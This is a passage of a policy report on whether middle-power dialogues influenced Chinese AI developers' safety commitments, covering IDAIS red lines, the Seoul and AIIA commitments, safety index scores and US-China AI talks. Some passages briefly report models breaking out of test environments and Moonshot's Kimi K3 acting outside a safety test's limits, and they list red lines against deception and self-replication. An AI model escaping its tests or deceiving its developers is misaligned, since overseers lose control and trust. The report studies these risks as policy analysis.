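Several of these people plainly have authority over models. The engineer in the Qinghe example had to go home and persuade her managers to run a test, but Zhang Peng would not have had to persuade anyone above him.

The Beijing statement also called for red lines, limits that no developer should cross. It proposed to prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. A chief executive who took this literally would need tests for each of those abilities. But people signed as individuals, and the statement did not bind Zhipu or ByteDance. Testers later found hacking ability in Zhipu's models, which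 would be hard to reconcile with a ban on developing systems that can carry out cyberattacks.

Six of the seven company signatures in the table come from the two meetings in China. The scientists also met company leaders separately at both. According to IDAIS, they presented the red lines to senior officials and chief executives in Beijing, and a statement on AI deception to officials and senior technology company executives in Shanghai. In Venice, the second day was for policymakers, and the published account mentions no Chinese executives other than Tang, who signed the statement.

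The simplest explanation is convenience, since a chief executive can spare an afternoon in Beijing more easily than several days in Italy. A meeting that Chinese officials also attend may feel politically safer than a trip abroad to discuss sensitive technology with Americans. But the figures do not prove that executives would refuse to travel, because the numbers are small, Tian Tian accounts for two of the signatures, and the organisers may have invited more companies when they met in China.

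American company staff are even rarer at IDAIS. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, was the only full-time employee of a leading American developer to sign at any of the first four meetings. So although IDAIS reaches Chinese company leaders, it gives them little chance to exchange views with their counterparts at American rivals. The Singapore exchange gives more chance for this, though its Chinese company guests are probably less senior.

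The fifth meeting returned to Britain, at the Royal Society in London, from 17 to 19 April 2026. Its statement warned that criminals and terrorists with few resources could acquire some of the hacking abilities of states within a year. The full text appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories called on governments and developers to set, in a legal agreement, the levels of hacking ability that would trigger tests before release and, where necessary, a delay. They thought voluntary promises were not enough and that delays were especially important for open-weight models.

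For biological risks, the statement recommends that developers of open-weight models filter dangerous knowledge out of training data. It describes this as one of the few safeguards that might work after release, but not a lasting solution on its own.

These requests concern the decisions that matter most for Chinese developers. Yao and Zhang supported them, which shows that Chinese scientists do not all share Fu Ying's confidence in openness. But Moonshot could lose users if it delayed a model, while a professor who recommends the delay risks nothing. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) presents the meeting as an achievement of the university's own scientists and names no company. Tsinghua would want to credit its own people, so the omission is not good evidence that companies were absent.

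Middle-power governments don't deserve much credit for IDAIS either. The Safe AI Forum's partners have been the Berggruen Institute in Venice, an Oxford University research group in London, and two Chinese research institutes in Shanghai. The forum takes no money from companies that develop AI, and the published accounts list no government funders. The two meetings in Britain therefore show that private organisers can bring Chinese scientists there, but not that hosting by the British government works.

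Singapore's government, however, seems to have learned from the IDAIS series. The head of its AI Safety Institute signed the statements in Beijing and Venice, and a senior IMDA official signed in Venice, before Singapore held its own exchange. Six of the eight people who planned that exchange had signed at least one IDAIS statement. By 2026 all four IDAIS founders were on the exchange's steering committee, and four of the new contributors from mainland China, including Hu Naying and Tian Tian, had signed the Shanghai statement the previous summer. The private series may have helped Singapore find guests it would otherwise have missed.

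### Canada and South Korea

The Canadian and South Korean governments give little support to meetings with Chinese developers. Canada contributes mainly through Mila's work on the International AI Safety Report and the reputation of Bengio, who attracts Chinese scientists to almost every venue. The public record does not show that either has brought many Chinese companies to Canada.

The Canadian embassy helped to organise a bilateral Track 1.5 meeting on AI in Seoul on 9 July 2025, with a Canadian foundation and a South Korean policy institute. APF Canada's *Summary Report* describes how officials, companies and academics from the two countries discussed supplying Canadian gas to power South Korean AI and using South Korean chips in Canadian data centres. Competition between the United States and China was part of the background, but the meeting was not an attempt to talk to China.

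Mila's *Canadian AI Going Global* (2025) gives a similar impression of Canada's priorities. It reports on work with France, Italy, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, a royal visit from Sweden, and delegations from Germany, Britain, Japan and South Korea during Canada's G7 presidency. It does not mention China. The article promotes Mila's successes and may leave out quieter contacts, but Mila would probably have mentioned dialogue with China if it had considered it one of its main international projects.

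South Korea has done more, hosting the AI Seoul Summit, where Zhipu made its pledge, and sending people from its AI Safety Institute to both Singapore exchanges. Since the summit, though, its most visible cooperation has been with other middle powers. On 15 May 2026, three days before the second exchange opened, the British embassy in Seoul hosted an event on the International AI Safety Report with UK AISI and the Korea Development Institute (KDI), a government think tank. KDI's *'2026 International AI Safety Report' Presentation and Discussion Event Held* lists only British and South Korean speakers and panellists, apart from Stephen Clare, one of the report's lead writers.

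The South Korean institute and Singapore tested AI agents together for six months, using 12 scenarios and separate testing systems. Both teams found that an agent could complete its task perfectly while leaking sensitive data. Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads the South Korean institute, took the joint work as evidence that countries can cooperate without having the same laws. If so, a Chinese institute could join such a study, and a Chinese developer could offer a model for it. That would involve company engineers in practical work instead of a discussion about priorities.

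Chinese company staff spoke in Seoul on 6 July 2026, at a workshop of nearly 200 people that FAR.AI held alongside ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Jiayu Shen of Alibaba presented the company's Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. It turns six principles into 43 guidelines and ranks instructions by who gives them, so that an app's users can't override its developer. Alibaba publishes the document and revises it after expert review and public questionnaires. Shen said the company still could not check whether a model followed the whole document consistently. Researchers from Tsinghua and Fudan universities also gave talks, on checking the individual steps of an agent's work and on creating realistic situations in which a model might misbehave.

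This was a better opportunity for technical exchange than most diplomatic dialogues. Shen described work that Alibaba was doing and identified an unsolved problem. The programme also included people from OpenAI, UK AISI and South Korea's institute. But Shen had come to present an existing document. OpenAI has published a document with the same name since 2024, so Alibaba had an example to follow without any meeting.

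The workshop is also weak evidence of South Korea's influence as a host. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* identifies FAR.AI as the organiser and mentions no South Korean government funding. Machine-learning researchers from China were likely to be in Seoul that week for ICML anyway. A middle power that wants to meet more of them could cheaply add a safety workshop to a conference that company engineers already attend to present their research and recruit staff.

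### Evidence that would settle the question

Job titles would be the easiest evidence to provide. IDAIS already publishes them, and Singapore has published contributors' names and employers, so adding their job titles would reveal little private information. If the Alibaba and ByteDance contributors run safety testing or approve releases, the case for direct influence would be considerably stronger. If they work on standards or government relations, the host would have gained useful contacts, but someone else in the company would have to adopt the ideas.

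A list of invitations, or just a count of refusals by type of company, would help explain why DeepSeek, Moonshot and the others were absent. If Singapore never invited them, it could do so for the next exchange. If they declined twice, more invitations probably wouldn't help, and the organisers might do better to approach them through CAICT or at a meeting in China.

Titles and invitations would still not show what happened after the meetings, so the companies would have to report what their staff learned. Alibaba's Model Spec is a practical place to look because the company revises it publicly. A note crediting a new guideline to a discussion in Seoul or Singapore would show that a meeting had led to a change in written policy. A ByteDance engineer's account of a test the company adopted after the second exchange would be just as useful if it included the date and whether ByteDance had already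 planned the test.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute is preparing a national edition of the International AI Safety Report. It fits 26 cases from South Korean companies, universities and public bodies into the report's framework, in areas such as technical safeguards and risk management. A similar Chinese edition could show which developers had adopted which safeguards, and when. CAICT would be well placed to compile it, since it already works with Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu and sent two people to Singapore.

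## Whether Chinese companies changed their conduct

Middle-power hosts have asked companies for specific promises only once, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Britain and South Korea announced there that 16 companies had agreed to publish the level of risk at which they would hold back a model. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among them, and two years later it had not done so. Chinese developers have changed in other ways since then. Seventeen companies made safety promises at home, and Zhipu delayed releasing a model's weights. The Seoul text probably influenced the wording of the promises at home, but pressure within China and events in the United States explain most of the other changes better than the dialogues do.

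### What the companies promised in Seoul

The terms appear in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to:

1. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them;
2. publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025;
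3. not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

A developer might, for example, set its hacking threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended company without human help. It would then test each new model for that ability. If the model succeeded, the developer would have to add safeguards and test again, and withhold the model if the safeguards failed. The companies also agreed to consider foreseeable misuse. For an open-weight model, that includes users removing the safeguards, so the third promise is hardest to keep for developers that publish their weights, as Zhipu does.

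Nine of the 16 companies were American, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The others came from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Canada, France and China. The UK government highlighted China's involvement in its announcement, although only one company was Chinese. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the people who drafted the commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit because they knew the promises would be worth less without Chinese participation.

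Two more Chinese companies joined later. The UK government updated its official list on 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit began. According to MLex (2025), the update added the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Baidu are not on the list.

The promises carry no penalty for a company that breaks them. Companies may also keep details private if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, though they should still share those details with trusted parties such as their home governments. Zhipu's home government, China, had little part in the summit. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* explains that China was invited only to the ministers' meeting on the second day. The hosts had announced the company promises on the first day.

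There was already reason to doubt voluntary promises. Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to let Britain's safety institute test their models before release, but three had reportedly not done so by April 2024. Computer Weekly mentioned this in *AI Seoul Summit*, its report on the new commitments, and quoted Bengio as saying that the commitments would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

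### The promises Chinese companies made at home

In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 Chinese companies signed the AIIA Commitments. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance's cloud business, and all three Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. Moonshot was the most important company that did not sign. The six commitments (China AI Industry Alliance, 2024) overlap with the Seoul text in some places and are much weaker in others.

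| Subject | Seoul Commitments | AIIA Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no definition |
| Response when risk is too high | Add safeguards; if they fail, do not develop or deploy | None |
| Publication | A safety framework by February 2025 | Information about safety measures and the model's limits, with no deadline |
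| Testing | For severe and new threats, by the company's own testers and outsiders | Before a release or update, with priority for reasoning and for uses such as health care, finance and law |
| Responsibility | Clear roles and enough resources | A named leader and specialist teams |
| Security | Protection of unreleased weights, including from insiders | Protection of training data, user data and infrastructure |
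| Open-source models | No separate clause | "Appropriate safety measures", with no details |

The first two rows matter most. In the invented example, Qinghe held back its weights for two months after a bad test result. A Seoul signatory should have decided in advance which test results would rule out release, and would have to hold back the model until it fixed the problem. Under the AIIA text, Qinghe could run its tests, mention the danger in the model's documentation and publish the weights on schedule.

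The tests differ in purpose too. The AIIA text stresses whether a model is reliable enough for a hospital or a bank, and does not call for tests of whether the model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network. But it covers data security in more detail than the Seoul text does, and it has a clause on open-source projects, where Chinese companies are strongest, though that clause names no measures.

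### How much the Chinese text owes to Seoul

Singer sees good reasons to believe that Seoul "directly inspired" the Chinese commitments. He points to similar promises, sometimes in identical language, to attack models to find weaknesses, be open about their abilities and limits, and give people responsibility for safety. Because Chinese companies had been approached earlier, some of them knew about the Seoul project before its launch. He also sees a familiar pattern of China launching a domestic version of an international idea, in its own political vocabulary, before joining the international one. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

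Singer convenes Track II dialogues, so he has some stake in this conclusion, and the similar wording he cites is weaker evidence than it looks. The Seoul text repeats, almost word for word, several of the voluntary promises that the White House obtained from seven American companies in July 2023, including promises to report a model's capabilities and limitations and to use AI on the world's greatest challenges. Chinese drafters could have taken those ideas from the American promises. The Seoul and Chinese texts also both call for managing risks throughout an AI system's life, but the G7's code of conduct had already done so in October 2023.

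The form of the Chinese text also has a domestic precedent. AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials produced an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, so CAICT did not need a foreign summit to get the idea of asking companies for signatures. Singer himself reports that the working groups' recommendations became a basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

Even so, Singer is probably right that Seoul had some influence. CAICT, which helps run the AIIA, knew about the Seoul Commitments, because its 2024 guide to AI risk describes them. The timing also fits. The preamble to the AIIA text calls such promises "key to earning the trust of the global community", which suggests that the document was not meant only for Chinese regulators.

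Since that guide covers the promise to set thresholds, CAICT probably left them out of the AIIA text deliberately. A Chinese speaker at the summit, Concordia AI head Brian Tse, had argued for something similar, calling for international red lines, early-warning tests, and responses that begin when a model crosses a threshold. Singer's explanation is that Beijing wanted AI to help the economy and did not want to appear to restrict the industry, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage.

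The host influenced Chinese companies, but only on some points. At the request of a think tank under China's industry ministry, the companies accepted the parts of the Seoul text that were easy for them to follow, but they did not accept the part that could have delayed a model.

### Zhipu's missing framework

Zhipu should have published its framework by 10 February 2025, when the French summit began. It had not done so by 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), so there are no thresholds, examples or stopping procedures to assess. The other two Chinese signatories also failed to comply at first. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written after the World AI Conference of July 2025, reported that none of the Chinese companies had fulfilled the Seoul Commitments and that compliance was patchy worldwide.

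One non-Chinese company, the leading French developer Mistral, also signed in Seoul but had published no framework by June 2026, even though France hosted the summit that served as the deadline. Zhipu's failure is therefore not good evidence that Chinese companies take promises made abroad less seriously than other companies do, but it does show that a promise to a middle-power host is easy to ignore.

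Zhipu still has some interest in foreign safety efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported in December that the company had indicated it was developing a plan for existential risk (risk to humanity's survival). Two months earlier, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. No leader of the other eight companies in the 2026 index signed, although 15 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. Zhang also signed the call for red lines at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing.

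Zhipu's lack of a framework is harder to excuse because Zhang, who runs the company, has twice put his name to limits stricter than anything in the Seoul text. Zhipu can hardly have been unaware of the idea or lacked a senior supporter of it. The company encountered the idea and endorsed it in public, but did not adopt a framework, which would have turned the endorsement into a written policy that customers, rivals and governments could hold it to.

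The hosts could have made the failure more embarrassing. The UK government last updated its page three days before the deadline, to add new signatories, so the page does not record which companies kept the promise. Adding a column with the date of each company's framework would take almost no work. But it might annoy some companies, and a host that wants Chinese guests at its next meeting may prefer to let a private group name the companies that missed the deadline.

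### What the AIIA signatories have disclosed

CAICT has done more to follow up on its list. In March 2025 it began collecting examples of how companies were carrying out the commitments, and in July it published brief summaries of 43 common practices on a new website. AI Safety in China found the summaries fairly generic, without details of what individual companies did. For example, a reader could learn that signatories test their models, but not whether DeepSeek ran a particular test or what the result was.

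CAICT and the AIIA released a new version of the commitments at the same time, at an event CnAISDA organised in Shanghai. The first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth, on research, now also covers preventing "frontier" risks and assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations, though it does not define either. Under a new seventh commitment, companies take part in international dialogues on safety and share good practice. Chinese companies that send people to Singapore can now say they are keeping a promise made at home, which may help hosts attract participants. None of the changes added thresholds or a duty to stop.

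Five more companies signed, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo and the network equipment maker ZTE, but none was a leading model developer. Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek took part in this round. AI Frontiers described it as conspicuously absent, but AI Safety in China said the new companies joined all 17 original signatories, and the Future of Life Institute still treats DeepSeek as a signatory.

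In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had not signed anything in Seoul, published a risk management framework with Concordia AI. It is the closest Chinese equivalent to a Seoul framework. It sets red lines and earlier warning signs in areas including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. The laboratory's researchers then tested 18 advanced models, Chinese and foreign, to see whether any had reached these red lines or warning signs.

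AI Frontiers reported that the laboratory's researchers ran some of this work on Inspect, testing software built by Britain's AI Security Institute. Their use of a British product is unusually clear evidence that a middle power influenced safety work in China. But Inspect is free to download, so Britain had this influence by building a good tool and did not need to host anyone. The laboratory also cannot decide when Zhipu or Alibaba releases a model.

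Much of the testing in China now takes place outside the companies. On 10 February 2026, CAICT launched a new version of its safety benchmark that covers frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. CAICT also invites Chinese companies to register for its safety assessments (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). Concordia AI monitors advanced models itself. It reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August that its measures of risk had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold (*AI Safety in China*). The public can learn about risks from these tests even if a developer stays silent, but the tests don't oblige the developer to act on the results.

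### Chinese and Western companies on the same scale

The most direct comparison between Chinese and Western companies is the index from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the companies, and the institute averaged their grades into a score between 0 and 4.3 for each company.

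| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published its own safety framework | Answered the institute's survey | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.32 |
| Zhipu | Yes | No | Yes | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | 0.47 |
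| Mistral | Yes | No | No | 0.33 |

None of the three Chinese companies had published a framework, while five of the other six had. All three received an F for risk assessment, where the reviewers found little or nothing to grade. The regional gap is smaller on other measures. Zhipu and Alibaba both scored higher than the American company xAI and the French company Mistral.

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, reviewed the first International AI Safety Report and was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey. Alibaba did none of these things, yet it scored only one hundredth of a point lower on the index. The reviewers considered Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with some safety research and plans for handling incidents. They praised Alibaba for better benchmark results than they had expected and for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. If signing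 the commitments made Zhipu safer overall, the effect was too small to show in the index scores.

The scores have several limits. The institute relies mostly on public information, so it can't tell a company that does no testing from one that tests in private. It covers only three Chinese developers and leaves out Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. It assessed Zhipu's GLM-5 and DeepSeek's V3.2, which both companies have since replaced. Two reviewers, Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, take part in the international dialogues. The institute also gave its reviewers a guide to China's regulations to reduce bias against Chinese companies, so some Chinese grades reflect what the law requires more than what the companies chose to do.

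The index also found no detailed public description of how Alibaba's models should behave. A month after the cut-off date, an Alibaba employee presented such a document, the company's Model Spec, at the workshop in Seoul. Alibaba's next score may therefore be higher.

### The retreat among Western signatories

A Western framework doesn't guarantee restraint either. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced a firm promise to pause with a promise to consider it, depending partly on what its competitors were doing. One reviewer thought this retreat had damaged safety frameworks across the industry.

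Chinese companies affect their competitors' promises even if they never attend a meeting. A promise that depends on what competitors do gets weaker with every competitor that hasn't made a similar one, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have published no thresholds. A credible framework from Zhipu could therefore have had some effect on companies in California as well as Beijing, because it would have removed one excuse for weakening their promises. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option to slow or pause development, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time and can check on one another.

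Law may also partly explain the Western companies' record. The institute noticed American companies publishing fuller frameworks as deadlines approached under European and US state laws. California now requires large developers to report serious safety incidents, and New York has passed a similar law. Zhipu faced no equivalent Chinese requirement to publish thresholds. The gap between Western and Chinese companies may therefore reflect differences in regulation as much as differences in how seriously each group took its promise in Seoul.

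### Which explanation fits each change

Some of the wording of the AIIA Commitments comes from Seoul, but the signatures are easier to explain by the role of CAICT, the organiser. A company that turns CAICT down may miss a chance to influence the next binding rule. Neither a stock listing nor foreign customers can explain all 17 signatures, since the signatories include state-owned telecoms companies with quite different owners and markets.

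Chinese law best explains how the companies handle incidents. For DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, the index lists the same two sets of Chinese rules on reporting unlawful content and misuse, and no voluntary commitments. The reviewers criticised all three for leaving extreme risks to the government, and one reviewer called this "complete passivity". If a dialogue had changed these companies, they would probably have adopted at least one practice that the law did not require.

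Zhipu's relative openness with foreigners is harder to attribute to Chinese rules, none of which requires a company to answer an American non-profit's survey. The January 2026 stock listing is not a good explanation either, because Zhipu had signed in Seoul and reviewed the International AI Safety Report long before it. Its overall grade slipped from D to D- in the first index after the listing, though the institute had added two indicators and a reviewer in the meantime. Zhipu's leaders may have wanted good relations with foreign researchers, which would explain why it both accepted the invitation to Seoul and answered the survey, without either one causing the other.

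Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 deserves the most attention, because the company held back something its users wanted. It also looks more like the result of a dialogue than any other change. The IDAIS meeting in London had called for such delays four months before. Zhipu's chief executive and chief scientist had both signed earlier IDAIS statements, so the idea could easily have reached them.

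But Zhipu had more immediate reasons. American companies had begun to restrict models that were very good at hacking, and in June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend one of them within days of its release. Around the time of Kimi K3's release in July, China's commerce ministry consulted Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreigners' ability to download model weights, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Zhipu might well have wanted to show that it could manage a risky release itself before the ministry imposed limits.

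Foreign users probably influenced Zhipu's conduct too. Axios reported that Zhipu presented GLM-5.3 as a gift to defenders and offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for bugs. Hugging Face had already used the previous model to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help. Zhipu therefore had a reputation with security teams abroad that a reckless release would have harmed.

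The decision most likely resulted from a combination of the model's test results, the American example and pressure from Beijing, with the dialogues at most making it easier to defend. Zhipu also fell short of what it had promised in Seoul. It named no threshold, so nobody outside the company can tell whether two weeks of work made the model safe enough. Zhipu acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified the weights after release.

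By October other developers were acting as well. Concordia AI's newsletter reported that ByteDance had created a new safety department and that Moonshot had put curbs on offensive hacking in Kimi. ByteDance had sent someone to the second Singapore exchange and Moonshot had not, so attendance alone can't explain both changes. Both also came after September, when China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and biological risks and TC260 issued a third version of its safety framework. In July, British and American government testers had published their findings on Kimi K3's hacking ability. If those findings influenced Moonshot, Britain affected the company more by testing its model than by hosting dialogues.

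### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts that a different group of companies will change first. A Chinese rule should affect every developer with a public service in China at about the same time. Pressure from foreign customers should affect the developers with the most business abroad. A stock listing should change Zhipu but not DeepSeek, which has no public shareholders. If the Singapore exchange has an effect, Alibaba and ByteDance should make changes that Tencent and Baidu, which had no contributors there, do not.

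A researcher could check by recording which of the ten principles in the Companion Report on AI agents each of those four companies followed before the May 2026 exchange, and again a year later. If Alibaba and ByteDance had begun to narrow an agent's permissions at every step, Tencent and Baidu had not, and no Chinese standard required or recommended it, that would be better evidence than anything available now. It would be stronger still if the records showed that all four had been adopting the principles at the same pace before the meeting. Four companies are too few for a firm conclusion, though, and the two that sent staff may have cared more about safety from the start.

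Company documents could show the cause more directly. If Zhipu publishes its framework and it sets thresholds at which the company must stop, that would suggest the framework drew on the Seoul commitments. Similar thresholds in TC260's grading standard would suggest the same origin. A dated note on the framework's sources would be stronger evidence. Zhipu could also publish the test results that led it to delay GLM-5.3 and the score it would have considered safe. Doing so would deliver much of what it promised in 2024.

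CAICT may hold the most useful records. If it published its examples from the AIIA signatories by company, with the date each practice began, outsiders could see which companies acted before a rule required them to. Its drafts of the AIIA Commitments would show whether the text ever included thresholds and, if so, who removed them.

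## Whether a middle-power host is still needed

When Singapore held its first scientific exchange in April 2025, the United States and China had not held official talks on AI risks for almost a year. Those talks resumed in 2026, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese government has also built up its own venues, one of which drew staff from more of the leading Chinese developers than the Singapore exchange did. The two governments no longer need a middle power to bring them together, and Chinese companies can discuss safety with foreigners at home. But companies had no visible part in the official talks, and no American developer contributed to the main Chinese report, whereas staff of Chinese and American companies worked on the same text in Singapore.

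### Beijing's own venues

Shanghai hosts the World AI Conference every July. At the 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point plan for governing AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) expected China to use WAICO to build agreement among governments and then coordinate their positions at the United Nations. Basu also expected WAICO to expand China's network of centres that train people and build AI infrastructure in developing countries.

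Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed WAICO. Two months later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*), and China's legislature ratified it in November. WAICO is therefore more than a proposal, but its support is limited. By comparison, about 80 countries and UN bodies belong to a group on AI training that China co-chairs at the United Nations, so many of Beijing's partners probably chose not to sign.

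WAICO's members are governments, and its aims, such as beneficial, safe and fair AI, are so broad that any developer could support them without changing what it does. Chinese companies are more involved in the events around the Shanghai conference. In July 2025 the city also hosted an IDAIS meeting with technology executives and the presentation of the new version of the AIIA Commitments.

### The World Internet Conference report

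The closest Chinese equivalent to Singapore's texts is a report on the safety of advanced AI that the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation, published in November 2026. It is the first in a planned annual series. Zeng Yi, who has been China's nominee to the International AI Safety Report's expert panel, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge.

The list of contributors includes fifteen people from Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent. The second Singapore exchange had five contributors from Chinese companies in total. The table compares the two lists for the main developers.

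| Developer | Singapore Consensus, May 2026 | World Internet Conference report, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Ant Group, Huawei | Yes | Yes |
| ByteDance | Yes | No |
| Baidu, MiniMax, Tencent | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu | No | No |
| Leading American developers | Yes | No |

Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent are evidently willing to put staff forward for a safety report that foreigners help to write, at least when a Chinese organisation publishes it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are missing from both lists, so distance may not be why they stayed away from Singapore. A host that wants to reach those three needs something other than a better invitation to a general conference.

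Alibaba, Ant and Huawei each put forward different people for the two texts. Each company may simply have several employees who work on safety. But if separate teams handle foreign and domestic meetings, what one employee learns in Singapore may not reach colleagues who advise Chinese organisations. CAICT is better connected because Hu Naying, who works on the AIIA's safety promises, contributed to both texts.

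The list of contributors overstates how much the companies did. It includes members of the organisation's safety programme as well as people who supplied text or comments, so some of those listed may have done very little. The writing group came entirely from Chinese universities, Zeng's institute and the World Internet Conference. Foreign contributors included Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton, the British Standards Institution and SaferAI, a French non-profit. British experts can evidently influence a Chinese text without the British government hosting a dialogue.

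### Present harms and catastrophic risks in the Chinese report

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh divide risks into five areas and treat three as the most pressing: crime and misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems such as hospitals or power grids. They have the most evidence for these three. A monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counted about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in the media in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than that in the first eight months of 2026. The count reflects press coverage as well as actual harm, according to a footnote.

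For catastrophic risks, which include loss of control, the evidence comes mainly from tests and expert judgement, but the report's wording is stronger than that of most Chinese guidance. It warns that nobody has rigorous scientific guarantees that people could control a superintelligence, and advises caution in research that could lead to one.

The remedies differ as well. For fraud and similar harms, the report recommends quick containment and better reporting between platforms. For urgent dangers whose damage could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance, and keeping the option of postponing a release. It particularly emphasizes these precautions for advances that could lead to superintelligence, though it has little evidence of actual harm from catastrophic risks so far.

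CAICT and the AIIA left thresholds out of their 2024 commitments, which Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent signed. Two years later, employees of those companies are listed as contributors to a report that recommends thresholds. This is a real shift in what a Chinese organisation will publish with company staff as contributors. The report doesn't commit the companies to anything, because it doesn't represent any institution's position. For open-weight models, its summary recommends prompt detection of risks and clear responsibility, which is milder than the IDAIS call in London for developers to delay dangerous releases.

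A Chinese venue may also find it harder to discuss Chinese failures. The report cites cases at OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that models have broken out of test environments and affected real systems. It cites no Chinese case there, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 had also acted outside the limits of a safety test, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). This may be only because OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed accounts that were easy to cite, but a reader in Beijing would still learn only about American companies' failures from this passage.

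### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. Yet the White House's summary of the visit, *Fact Sheet* (2026), covered aircraft, beef and soybeans but left out AI.

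US Treasury Secretary Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent said he wanted "more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion. When Xi visited Washington a few days later, the two governments agreed to set up the notification channel.

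| Meeting | What American officials reported | What Chinese officials or state media reported |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | Future talks on AI "protocols" | A "constructive exchange" and a new intergovernmental dialogue |
| New York, 20 September | A proposal to notify each other of incidents | Talks on issues "relating to AI" |
| Washington, 24 September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet again by November, and an incident channel | An incident channel |
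| Shenzhen, 19 November | Agreement that people must take part in major military decisions | Xi's call for closer coordination on AI safety and for human control |

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that gives the American account of the Washington summit. The new name for the dialogue reflects Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel, but that the summit brought no major breakthrough.

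Expectations for Shenzhen were higher. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that in October officials discussed making AI cooperation one of the meeting's results. On 11 November Bessent said at a dinner in New York that he hoped to build the notification channel in Shenzhen and to compare rules for testing large models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Comparing testing rules would have mattered to developers because it could have led to similar tests in both countries.

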